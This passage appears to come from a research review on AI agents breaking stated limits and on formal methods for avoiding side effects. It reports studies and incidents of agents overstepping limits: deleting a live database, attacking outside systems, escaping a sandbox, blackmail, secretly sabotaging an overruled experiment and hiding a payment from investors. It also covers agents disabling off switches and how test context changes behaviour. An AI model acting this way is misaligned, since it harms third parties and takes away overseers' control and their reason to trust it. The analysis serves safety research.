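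The agents could read the limits in their instructions, so missing limits did not cause the violations. Li and colleagues argue that the models knew they were doing wrong, because most of the models condemned their own runs when asked to grade them. This is some evidence, but being asked to look for misconduct gave the models a hint that they lacked while working. Some of the agents may have stopped considering the limit while they concentrated on the goal.

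Context also affects how often agents commit violations, in ways that are hard to predict. Two of the scenarios involve nearly the same work: checking whether experimental data pass a statistical threshold and writing a report. Agents committed violations in 67% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal.

Newer models were not reliably better. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors, and the violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases, from 40% to 63% for Grok and from 6% to 21% for GPT. No person checked the grades, and the models are no longer the strongest available, so these figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what an agent will do at work.

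*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the grading problem by having a program inspect the final state of the system. One of its three tasks is close to the server example. The agent must bring a record store under its size cap, but deleting everything the rules allow isn't enough, so it can finish only by deleting records under a legal hold. In the second task, the agent can finish only by deploying software without the required approval, and in the third, only by sending a partner customer data that the privacy policy protects.

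They then varied how strongly the prompt urged the agent to finish. In half of the runs without a user, the instructions told the agent to complete the task, and the system made it continue up to six times if it tried to stop. Across four models, this raised violations from 29% to 58%. The one commercial model went from 0% to 27%. This fits the trade-off that Jaipersaud and Creager found, since the extra instructions put more weight on finishing while the rule stays the same. However, a check of the final state can't distinguish an agent that read the rule and broke it from one that never registered it.

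Some evidence suggests that the agents already knew enough to break the rule less often. In further runs with the three open models, a simulated user replied after each of the agent's steps. When the user said "I trust you. Keep going", the agents broke the rule in 65% of runs, about as often as when they worked alone under the same pressure (69%). The rate was 42% when the user instead asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why, though the question contained no information about the rule.

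Pressure also matters in other benchmarks. *Concordat* (2026) tested customer service agents that had to get a customer's explicit agreement before making a change. It reports no violations with cooperative customers, but when customers applied pressure, agents broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku and 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) reports that eight models broke constraints in 8.5% to 40.6% of cases on economic tasks.

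*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents with a simulated user who pressured them over several turns. A model judged 47% of the runs unsafe on average. In one run, the agent looked up a building permit and found that the fire inspection was still pending. The user kept pushing, and two turns later the agent recorded all inspections as passed and closed the permit anyway. Adding a line to the prompt that strictly prohibited out-of-scope actions lowered the unsafe rate in most risk categories.

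### From blackmail to sabotage

Much of this research follows Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment. In simulated companies, models from several developers blackmailed an executive or leaked confidential documents when this would protect their goal or prevent their replacement. They often did so despite direct instructions not to. This behavior is closer to the argument that some things help with almost any goal than to the argument from omission, because the models were protecting their ability to keep operating. At the time, Anthropic had seen no such behavior in real deployments.

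Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in newer models and found several, which they describe in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, but the project lead has overruled it. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment or its results and presented the work as legitimate. In another eight, it interfered but told the team.

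Among the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in 1 of 20 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 placed holds or changed files without permission in 13 runs, GPT-5.5 in 7, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2.

The argument from omission does not explain this sabotage. The agent was working against the goal it had received, not taking a shortcut to it. The project lead had also stated the limit by telling the agent that the decision was final. A planner that weighed the stated goal correctly would have had no reason to interfere.

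In a second scenario, which went wrong in the opposite direction, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing startup write to investors. It left a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder out of a reply and deleted the line that recorded the payment. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite board minutes to show approval for the payment. The agent did what the founder, its principal, wanted and harmed the investors, so a requirement that only protects the principal's interests would not have prevented this.

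### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* gives the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in staging, a test version of the software, when it ran into a credentials problem. It decided to fix this by deleting some cloud storage, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The storage held the live database, and the backups were lost with it.

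The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway, the hosting company, later recovered the data. In Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

The access premise holds most clearly here. The token gave the agent access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single environment. According to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, PocketOS had created the token for routine work and did not realise that it gave access to production. The omission premise also holds, since a task in staging would not normally mention the live data.

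But the goal and the limit do not seem to have conflicted in this case. Losing the customers' records did nothing to fix the credentials, so the case resembles the robot vacuum cleaner's accident. The agent most likely believed, wrongly, that the storage belonged only to staging. It said that it had guessed and had not checked whether other environments used the storage, but this is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible apology without any access to what caused its action. The better evidence is that deleting the production database would be a very strange way to repair a test version.

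Crane says the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules. According to ICAEW, the accountancy body, the rule that the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting cloud storage is not a git command. An engineer would understand that the reason for the rule also applies to deleting storage, but a check that compared the command with the rule's wording would have allowed it. The Replit agent, by contrast, broke a limit that plainly applied.

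### Attacks on real systems during tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises where the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

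| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data and deleted records at a company whose name resembled the fictional target's | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems after its own target shut down | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |

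In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied this incident as closely as the others.

The prompts in these cases left out the limits of the exercise, and the internet connection let the agents reach outside systems. The missing limits explain most of Opus 4.7's behaviour. The model recognised that the company was real and assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

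Mythos 5 is harder to classify. In July, Anthropic attributed the model's behavior largely to a false belief, because it kept writing that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic has since changed its view. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation, they judged that 79% came from real systems, whereas the model had identified only about 1% as real during the run. Anthropic also edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the software, adding stronger signs that the system was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without them.

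If the model had acted because it believed the systems were not real, changing that belief should have changed what it did. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, and even then it searched for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays. Anthropic concludes that the model was reckless and interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. So pressure to finish can produce a false belief. A rule like "never attack real systems" will not stop an agent under that pressure, because the agent will conclude that the systems are not real.

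Reminding Mythos 5 of the limit made it more likely to stop, but the effect weakened within three turns. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% if three turns had passed since the reminder.

The internal research model showed a milder form of the same bias. Its target had shut down, so it could not complete the exercise by any permitted means, and the original exercise did not clearly let it end a broken task without penalty. When Anthropic added an instruction allowing this, the model ended the task in every replay within four turns of discovering the shutdown.

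Two OpenAI cases from July 2026 also involved goals that the agents could not reach within the rules, as Lee and colleagues describe. In the larger one, many agents shared the goal of solving a set of evaluation tasks, some of which no model had ever solved. They communicated through an unapproved message board and went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other, OpenAI told a model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the task documentation asked for a public submission. The model left its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and submitted the results publicly. The second is a fairly clear case of a model ignoring a limit it knew about, although the documentation had given it a conflicting instruction.

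### Do contrived scenarios exaggerate the problem?

Researchers design many of these experiments to produce failures. Lynch and colleagues state that they deliberately searched for interesting failures and adapted the scenarios to particular models. Gemini's interference in 19 of 20 runs is therefore not an estimate of how often it would interfere in actual use. Critics have raised the same problem with the 2025 blackmail study. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the study's purpose was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people".

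A related complaint is that the scenarios leave the agent no good way to succeed. Most real tasks do have one, and the customer service agents in *Concordat* broke no rules when the customers cooperated. The chance of a violation in ordinary use is

P(violation) = P(conflict) × P(violation | conflict),

if we ignore violations that occur without any conflict. The experiments measure only the second factor. Suppose that one task in 200 can't be finished within the rules, and that the agent breaks them in 30% of those. Violations then occur in 0.15% of tasks, which sounds small but comes to 15 a day for a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day. Nobody has a good estimate of the first factor, and it probably varies a lot between workplaces.

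Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, but the evidence is mixed on whether they behave better or worse. In the 2025 study, a Claude model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much.

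The incidents answer part of this objection. The PocketOS task was routine work that nobody had designed to tempt an agent. A real case now also resembles the blackmail experiments. Lynch and colleagues recount that an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib, to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected. In the Claude incidents, Mythos 5 harmed real organisations while describing its surroundings as a simulation, so a model's suspicion that it is being tested does not guarantee that it will act safely.

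The incidents are weak evidence of how common such behavior is, because people report the dramatic cases. The Claude incidents also came from exercises that asked the model to hack something, with the safeguards of the released products switched off. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training and found no other case as serious as the four it had disclosed. Of those transcripts, 9.2 million showed possible signs of internet access. But when Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. We would expect both results if such conflicts are rare and agents often handle them badly.

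## Defining side effects so that a planner can avoid them

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) described nearly the same accident as the one on the server. Someone asks a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that have no copy on tape. Weld and Etzioni wanted a planner to detect such damage while choosing its actions. They proposed two kinds of condition, dont-disturb and restore, that a user could attach to any goal.

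### Naming what the agent must protect

The condition dont-disturb(C) forbids the agent to make C false at any point. C can have many instances. For example, "every file either exists or has a copy on tape" has one instance for each file. If a plan passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, it satisfies dont-disturb(C) when, for every instance c of C and every step j from 1 to n,

if s₀ ⊨ c, then sⱼ ⊨ c.

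The agent is responsible only for instances that held at the start, so it doesn't have to recover a file that was already missing. A plan with no actions therefore satisfies every dont-disturb condition, and two such conditions can never contradict each other, even if different people wrote them. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) study a stricter version, in which a forbidden condition must be false throughout the plan. Their planner learns during its search which states make the forbidden condition unavoidable.

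The condition restore(C) lets the agent break C along the way if it repairs the damage by the end:

if s₀ ⊨ c, then sₙ ⊨ c or G ⊨ ¬c.

The last part allows changes that the goal G itself requires. For example, an agent that uncompresses old mail files to search them has to compress them again before it finishes.

A dont-disturb condition overrides the goal. If the agent can reduce disk use only by deleting the documents, it must refuse the task. The agent satisfies a restore condition only when the goal allows it, so if the only way to carry out an order leaves a file uncompressed, the agent leaves it uncompressed. Weld and Etzioni reserve dont-disturb for damage so serious that the agent should never cause it, and treat restore as a background preference for tidiness. This ranking makes sense because a person can compress a file later but can't recover a deleted document.

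On the server, the administrator could put the backups under dont-disturb and the uncompressed logs under restore. The agent would then carry out the three-step plan, but it would leave the logs compressed because the other two reversible actions free only 160 GB. If the logs were under dont-disturb too, no plan would remain and the agent would have to refuse.

To enforce dont-disturb, the planner checks each action before adding it to the plan. It compares every effect of the action with every condition and works out when the effect would break the condition. Deleting a file, for instance, breaks the condition about tape copies unless that file has one. When the planner finds a possible violation, it has four options:

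1. **Disavow:** the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage.
2. **Confront:** the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, and the planner makes sure that they don't arise.
3. **Evade:** the planner makes the condition hold in another way, here by copying the file to tape.
4. **Refuse:** the planner drops the action and looks for another.

For a document that exists and has no copy, only evading and refusing are possible. The comparisons are quick, since the time for each one grows only with the number of effects and the length of the condition.

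The planner handles restore in two phases. It first finds a plan for the goal without considering side effects. Then it adds a clean-up goal for each thing the plan disturbed, and abandons any clean-up goal it can't achieve. This can go badly wrong if the first phase picks an action that can't be undone. If the administrator protected the backups only with restore, the planner could choose the one-step deletion, find no way to recover the backups, and abandon the goal of restoring them. Weld and Etzioni knew about this weakness but had not encountered it in the cases they investigated, because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

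The bigger limitation is that someone has to name the backups. An administrator who thinks of them can write the condition in one line, but the argument from omission concerns everything the administrator doesn't think of.

### Preserving facts, goals and policies

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, looked for ways to protect things that nobody has named. They define three kinds of side effect:

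- **A changed fact:** something that the plan makes true or false although the goal didn't ask for it.
- **A blocked goal:** a goal that another agent could have reached before the plan and can no longer reach afterwards.
- **A blocked policy:** another agent's particular way of reaching a goal, which worked before the plan and no longer works.

A plan can block a policy without blocking the policy's goal. For example, moving the archive stops the nightly billing job, but the job's owner could still produce the bills from the new location. A plan's score is the number of side effects of one kind that it causes, or their total weight if some matter more than others. If each weight is the probability that the next agent will want the blocked goal, the plan with the lowest score is the least likely to obstruct that agent.

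Planners can already find the cheapest plan when actions have costs, so Klassen and colleagues turn side effects into costs. To preserve facts, they rewrite the planning problem like this:

1. The original actions cost nothing.
2. Once the plan reaches the goal, a special action ends it, and none of the original actions can follow.
3. For every fact outside the goal, the planner must then add a bookkeeping action. If the fact is unchanged, this action is free. If the fact has changed, it costs 1.

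The cheapest solution therefore begins with a plan that changes as few facts as possible.

To preserve policies, the planner does the bookkeeping for each policy instead of each fact. It works backwards through the other agent's plan from that agent's goal, computing what must be true for the last action alone to reach the goal, then for the last two actions, and so on. If any of these conditions holds when the acting agent finishes, the other agent can still complete its plan, and the bookkeeping action carries no penalty. Otherwise, the penalty is the policy's weight.

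Preserving goals takes more work, because the planner has to search for a way each other agent could still reach its goal. A special action saves a copy of the state in which the acting agent finished. The planner then acts as each other agent in turn, tries to reach that agent's goal, and returns to the saved state before the next attempt. It adds a penalty equal to the weight of each goal it doesn't reach. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* proves that, in all three cases, the optimal solution gives the plan with the lowest score.

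Their main example is a robot truck that drives across a grid to a factory. The truck leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or a pile of wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals, but the truck can clean as many as three cells. One plan that includes cleaning leaves the beaver a way to the tree and the raccoon a way to the fountain, though not by the raccoon's usual path. That plan blocks one goal and two policies.

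Klassen and colleagues tested the method on this problem and on adapted versions of three standard planning domains, which involve flying passengers, painting floor tiles and storing crates. The table gives totals for the ten distinct problems, which contained 52 policies and 27 goals that a plan could block.

| What the planner minimised | Changed facts | Blocked policies | Blocked goals |
|---|---|---|---|
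| Nothing (ordinary planning) | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Blocked policies | – | 11 | – |
| Blocked goals | – | – | 1 |

Minimising changed facts helped other agents only a little. On the truck problem it reduced the changed facts from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals, and on one floor-painting problem it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Protecting goals directly worked much better, but it took between 14 and 97 seconds on these small problems, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning. Irrelevant objects also slowed the method. Tripling the number of objects in one storage problem increased the time to rewrite it from about 1 second to about 50.

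The method also assumes that the acting agent finishes before anyone else acts, and it protects only goals that others could pursue immediately afterwards.

### Counting lost options instead of changes

The server shows why counting changed facts can protect the wrong plan. Suppose that each step costs 1 and each side effect adds a penalty λ. Deleting the backups takes one step and changes one fact besides the free space. The three-step plan empties the cache, compresses the logs and moves the archive, which changes three facts. The totals are

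- deleting the backups: 1 + λ
- the three-step plan: 3 + 3λ.

The deletion scores better for every λ, and increasing λ widens the gap. An administrator who responded to this accident by increasing λ would therefore make it harder to prevent.

The result changes if λ is instead the penalty for making some states of the server permanently unreachable. Anyone can undo the steps of the three-step plan, so it makes no state unreachable and its total is 3. The deletion makes every state in which the backups exist unreachable, and if we count that as one loss, its total is 1 + λ. As with the penalty w on losing the backups, the safe plan has the lower total once λ exceeds 2, but this time nobody had to name the backups.

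Relative reachability is a precise version of this idea, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed for agents that learn from rewards. First they define how easily an agent can get from state x to state y:

reach(x, y) = max E[γᴺ].

Here N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, the maximum is over all policies, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes slower routes count for less. If γ = 1, reach(x, y) is simply the highest probability of ever arriving. The penalty for being in state s, compared with a baseline state b, is

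d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0),

where S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of them, and the sum is over every state x in S. It is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't offset losses. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times this penalty.

Suppose the server's state consists of four yes-or-no facts, one for each action in the administrator's table. All sixteen possible states are reachable at the start. Deleting the backups makes eight of them permanently unreachable, so with γ = 1 the penalty d is 1/2. The deletion's single step and weighted penalty then add up to 1 + λ/2, so the planner chooses the three-step plan once λ exceeds 4. The threshold rose from 2 to 4 only because the penalty is now measured in a different unit.

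Krakovna and colleagues preferred this average to a simpler measure, which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. Under the simpler measure, any irreversible action brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. In one of their gridworlds, small test environments made of square cells, the agent must push a box out of its way and cannot fully undo the push. The agent pushed the box into a corner, where it was stuck for good, when penalized with the simpler measure, but took a slightly longer path that left the box movable when penalized with relative reachability.

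But relative reachability also becomes insensitive to further damage once the damage is large. If a room contains vases that can each be whole or broken, breaking k of them puts a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵏ of the states out of reach. The penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and more than 0.999 for ten, so breaking an eleventh adds almost nothing to it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, possibly learned from human feedback. This could correct the problem, but it would also mean asking people what matters, which the measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

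Attainable utility preservation compares how well the agent could do at other tasks, instead of which states it could reach. In the version that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, present, the designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, each of which stands for a task the agent could have had. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that task. Doing nothing is the action ∅. The formulas are

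PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s),

where R is the reward for the actual task and R_AUP is the reward the agent maximises. Dividing by SCALE makes the penalty a share of everything the agent could otherwise achieve.

Suppose the auxiliary tasks on the server are restoring the database, searching the archive and reading old logs, and that the agent could collect 10 on each if it did nothing. Deleting the backups reduces the first to 0, which gives a penalty of 10λ/30, or λ/3. Moving the archive and compressing the logs each reduce one task from 10 to 9, so the three-step plan has a total penalty of about λ/15. It beats the deletion once λ exceeds about 7.5. If finishing the job is worth 10 steps to the administrator, the three-step plan also beats doing nothing until λ reaches about 105. Turner and colleagues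 suggest starting with a very high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. If the administrator does this, the agent's first useful plan will be the safe, three-step one.

They also found that the auxiliary tasks don't have to resemble anything people want. Five randomly generated reward functions were enough to prevent side effects in their gridworlds. Getting a box stuck in a corner makes many tasks harder, including random ones, so an agent that stays able to do a few random tasks will often stay able to do the one its designer should have specified.

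The penalty counts increases in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent that expects people to switch it off could disable the switch without penalty, because staying on improves its prospects at nearly every task. But counting increases also penalizes many useful changes, because they add to the agent's abilities. Many tasks need free disk space, so if one of them is an auxiliary task, the server agent would be penalized for freeing space as the administrator asked.

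### The choice of baseline

Each of these penalties depends on a baseline, the state of the world against which the planner measures the plan's side effects. The starting state works as a baseline when the agent is the only source of change, as Weld and Etzioni assumed, but not on a server with other users. If a colleague deletes an old project on purpose while the agent is working, the server can't return to its starting state and the agent incurs a penalty, so it has a reason to stop the colleague from deleting the project.

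Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this failure, which they call interference, in a gridworld version of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the sushi. But when the baseline was the starting state, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took a dish off the belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it.

The inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing the current state with the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The colleague's project is gone in both worlds, so its deletion carries no penalty. But this baseline also gives the agent a reason to undo its own good work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Suppose that without the agent, the disk would have filled up at midnight and stopped the database. After the agent frees the space and collects its reward, it is still penalized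 because the database is running, and it can end the penalty by stopping the database. In the corresponding gridworld, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

The stepwise inaction baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing at the current step, given everything it has already done. The agent incurs the penalty for rescuing the vase only once, when it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by returning the vase to the belt. Turner and colleagues compared all three baselines for attainable utility preservation. Besides interference and offsetting, they tested whether the agent disabled its off switch.

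| Baseline | Avoids interference | Avoids offsetting | Leaves the off switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column is less certain than the others. When Krakovna and colleagues ran the same off-switch test, agents using the starting-state baseline left the switch alone, so the result partly depends on the implementation.

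Comparing an action with doing nothing over a single step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Turner and colleagues work through an example in which the agent can disable its off switch now or one step later. With γ = 0.996, the value they used in their tests, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, while comparison with being switched off gives 250. The remedy is to simulate several steps of doing nothing after both the action and the initial step of inaction, then compare the outcomes. The successful agent in the table did this for nine steps.

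A harder objection is that doing nothing is sometimes disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it stops steering, the car crashes, so an agent judged against that outcome is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, an agent halfway through moving a live database might corrupt it by stopping, and using the corrupted database as the baseline would hide any smaller damage. A better default, such as "follow the road" or "finish the current transfer", would solve the problem, but nobody has a general way to define one.

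An agent can also cause side effects through a second agent. Suppose the server agent starts a script that will delete the backups in an hour. The backups are all still there when the script starts, and they disappear an hour later whether or not the server agent acts at that moment. Simulating ahead catches this if the simulation covers the full hour and correctly predicts what the script will do. That prediction is much harder if the second agent is itself a language model that decides how to free the space.

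Simulation doesn't help when the penalty measures only what the first agent can still do. If the second agent locks the backups in storage that only the first agent can open, the administrator loses access, but the penalty is small because the first agent could still restore the database. Klassen and colleagues give a similar example of a tall robot that puts an object on a shelf shorter agents can't reach. They propose counting the goals of other agents, which works if the administrator's goals are included. The gridworld tests don't include an agent that could create or instruct another one, so they don't show how readily a real agent would find this loophole.

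### Who describes the world?

The penalties also depend on the model of the world. If the model of the server omits the backups, none of these measures penalizes deleting them. If it distinguishes twenty states in which the backups are intact but only one in which they are gone, deleting them puts 20/21 of the states out of reach instead of half. Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking theorem, that the number of states depends on how someone wrote the model, therefore applies to relative reachability too. If the model includes a permanent log of every command, the agent can never return to a state with the old log, so every action looks irreversible.

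Some side effects don't appear in a model of physical facts. When the agent moves the archive, colleagues lose track of where it is, even though every file is intact. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the idea of side effects to such changes in what other agents know or believe, and adapts an existing method to avoid some of them in certain cases.

A sufficiently detailed model, however, makes relative reachability hard to compute. The measure compares every pair of states, and a server described by only forty yes-or-no facts has about a trillion states. Krakovna and colleagues call the exact measure intractable beyond gridworlds and propose using a sample of representative states. Attainable utility preservation is easier to compute because it needs only a value for each auxiliary task, but learning these values still takes a lot of practice or a good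 simulator.

Language models could write the missing descriptions. Klassen and colleagues expect models learned from data to have larger vocabularies than handwritten ones, which would let a planner detect more side effects. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested the accuracy of such descriptions. Five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, wrote formal models of nine simple games, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 ran and passed a check for internal consistency, but only 28 of those had the same structure as the reference model. The most common error was adding structure that the reference lacked.

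Two people can reasonably divide the same situation into states in different ways, so a mismatch isn't always a mistake. But a penalty that counts states gives a different result even when the difference is reasonable. The models also ran with reasoning switched off, which probably lowered the scores. Still, these were small games with fixed rules, and a company's server would be much harder to describe.

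### Tests with language-model agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argued that these penalties are useful only in fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because an agent in the real world can't observe the whole state. Researchers have since adapted parts of the idea to language-model agents, but nobody seems to have tried relative reachability itself or Klassen and colleagues' planners on such agents.

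Counting changed facts has returned as a way to test agents after they act. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models on 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change an agent made with a list of changes the user had authorised. Agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

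Most of the risk came from ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The instructions told the agents to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of these runs they made a change anyway. When the request was clear and the agent completed it, the rate of unauthorised changes was 4.1%. These figures count changes made without permission regardless of harm, so an unauthorised comment on a ticket counts as much as an email to the wrong customer. *ComplexMCP* (2026) similarly counts the parts of a simulated system that an agent changed but should have left alone. Such counts avoid the problem with the three-step plan because the designers of each task have already listed the changes it needs, but an administrator who delegates a new job has no such list.

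Other researchers have refined the idea of reversibility for tool-using agents. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for, and those it can't repair at all. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, also consider the cost of the repair. In their example, a shopping agent can remove an item it has added to the cart at a cost of 1. Undoing an order after the item has shipped costs at least 12, because the agent must return the item (10), search for it again (1) and put it back in the cart (1).

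The worst case for the order has no upper limit, because the item may repeatedly sell out before the agent can add it again. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent could act alone when undoing an action would take little effort even in the worst case, and ask a person otherwise. On the server, this rule would let the agent clear the cache but require it to ask before deleting the backups. Nobody has to choose λ, but the agent needs a correct model of what undoing each action involves. Canonaco and colleagues evaluated the rule on planning benchmarks, not on language-model agents.

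The closest test of an actual penalty comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They kept the form of attainable utility preservation but replaced the values Qᵢ, which are hard to compute for a language model, with scores from other language models acting as overseers. The penalty for an action a in state s is

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

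where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default action. The system picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the main agent's own rating of the action. After each step it adjusts the weight:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here ℓ is the harm observed at that step, α is the rate of harm the user is willing to accept, and η sets how fast the system adjusts. The system becomes more cautious after harm above α and less cautious after harmless steps. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm eventually falls to α or below if the default action is harmless and the overseers always score other actions differently from the default.

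The test used text adventure games in which players can gain points by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. The table shows averages over ten runs of one game. It counts only avoidable violations, meaning those beyond what the least harmful available action would have involved.

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Reward |
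|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| α = 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| α = 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| α = 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

At the loosest target, the penalty removed about 40% of the violations without reducing the reward. Stricter targets did reduce the reward. In a second test, on a coding agent that was sometimes told to insert security flaws, the method also kept the rate of flawed code close to the target, but the agent solved fewer tasks.

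These results show that a penalty of this form can steer a language-model agent, but not that it can protect things nobody has named. In the games, the overseers had instructions to look for particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as dishonesty and unfairness, and the default action was the one with the fewest violations on the benchmark's list. In the coding test, the overseers only had to flag anything suspicious or inconsistent with the style of the existing code, without knowing what flaws to expect. But the system still adjusted λ according to whether the chosen patch came from an agent that the researchers had told to plant a flaw. By contrast, the random reward functions of Turner and colleagues worked without any information about what counts as harm.

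The adjustment of λ also relies on the agent making mistakes, so those mistakes must be tolerable. In a game with a hundred steps, the system can learn from early violations how cautious to be. On the server, λ would rise only after the backups were gone. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

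## Turning requirements into statements a plan can be checked against

Researchers designed side-effect penalties for things that nobody has named, but the principal can often name what matters. The administrator might tell the agent, "Never delete a backup before you have verified a copy of it." A colleague would understand this, but a program that checks plans needs a statement that is definitely true or false of every possible series of actions. Dantas and colleagues call translating the sentence into such a statement the bottleneck in making agents' plans safe. Any mistake in the translation carries over into every later check.

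### Temporal logic over finite traces

The usual language for such statements is temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→). Because an agent's run ends, the version for finite traces, LTLf, fits best. At step i of a trace with n steps, its operators mean the following:

- **X φ (next):** there is a step i + 1, and φ holds there.
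- **F φ (eventually):** φ holds at some step from i to n.
- **G φ (always):** φ holds at every step from i to n.
- **φ U ψ (until):** ψ holds at some step from i to n, and φ holds at every step from i until then.
- **φ W ψ (weak until):** either φ U ψ or G φ.

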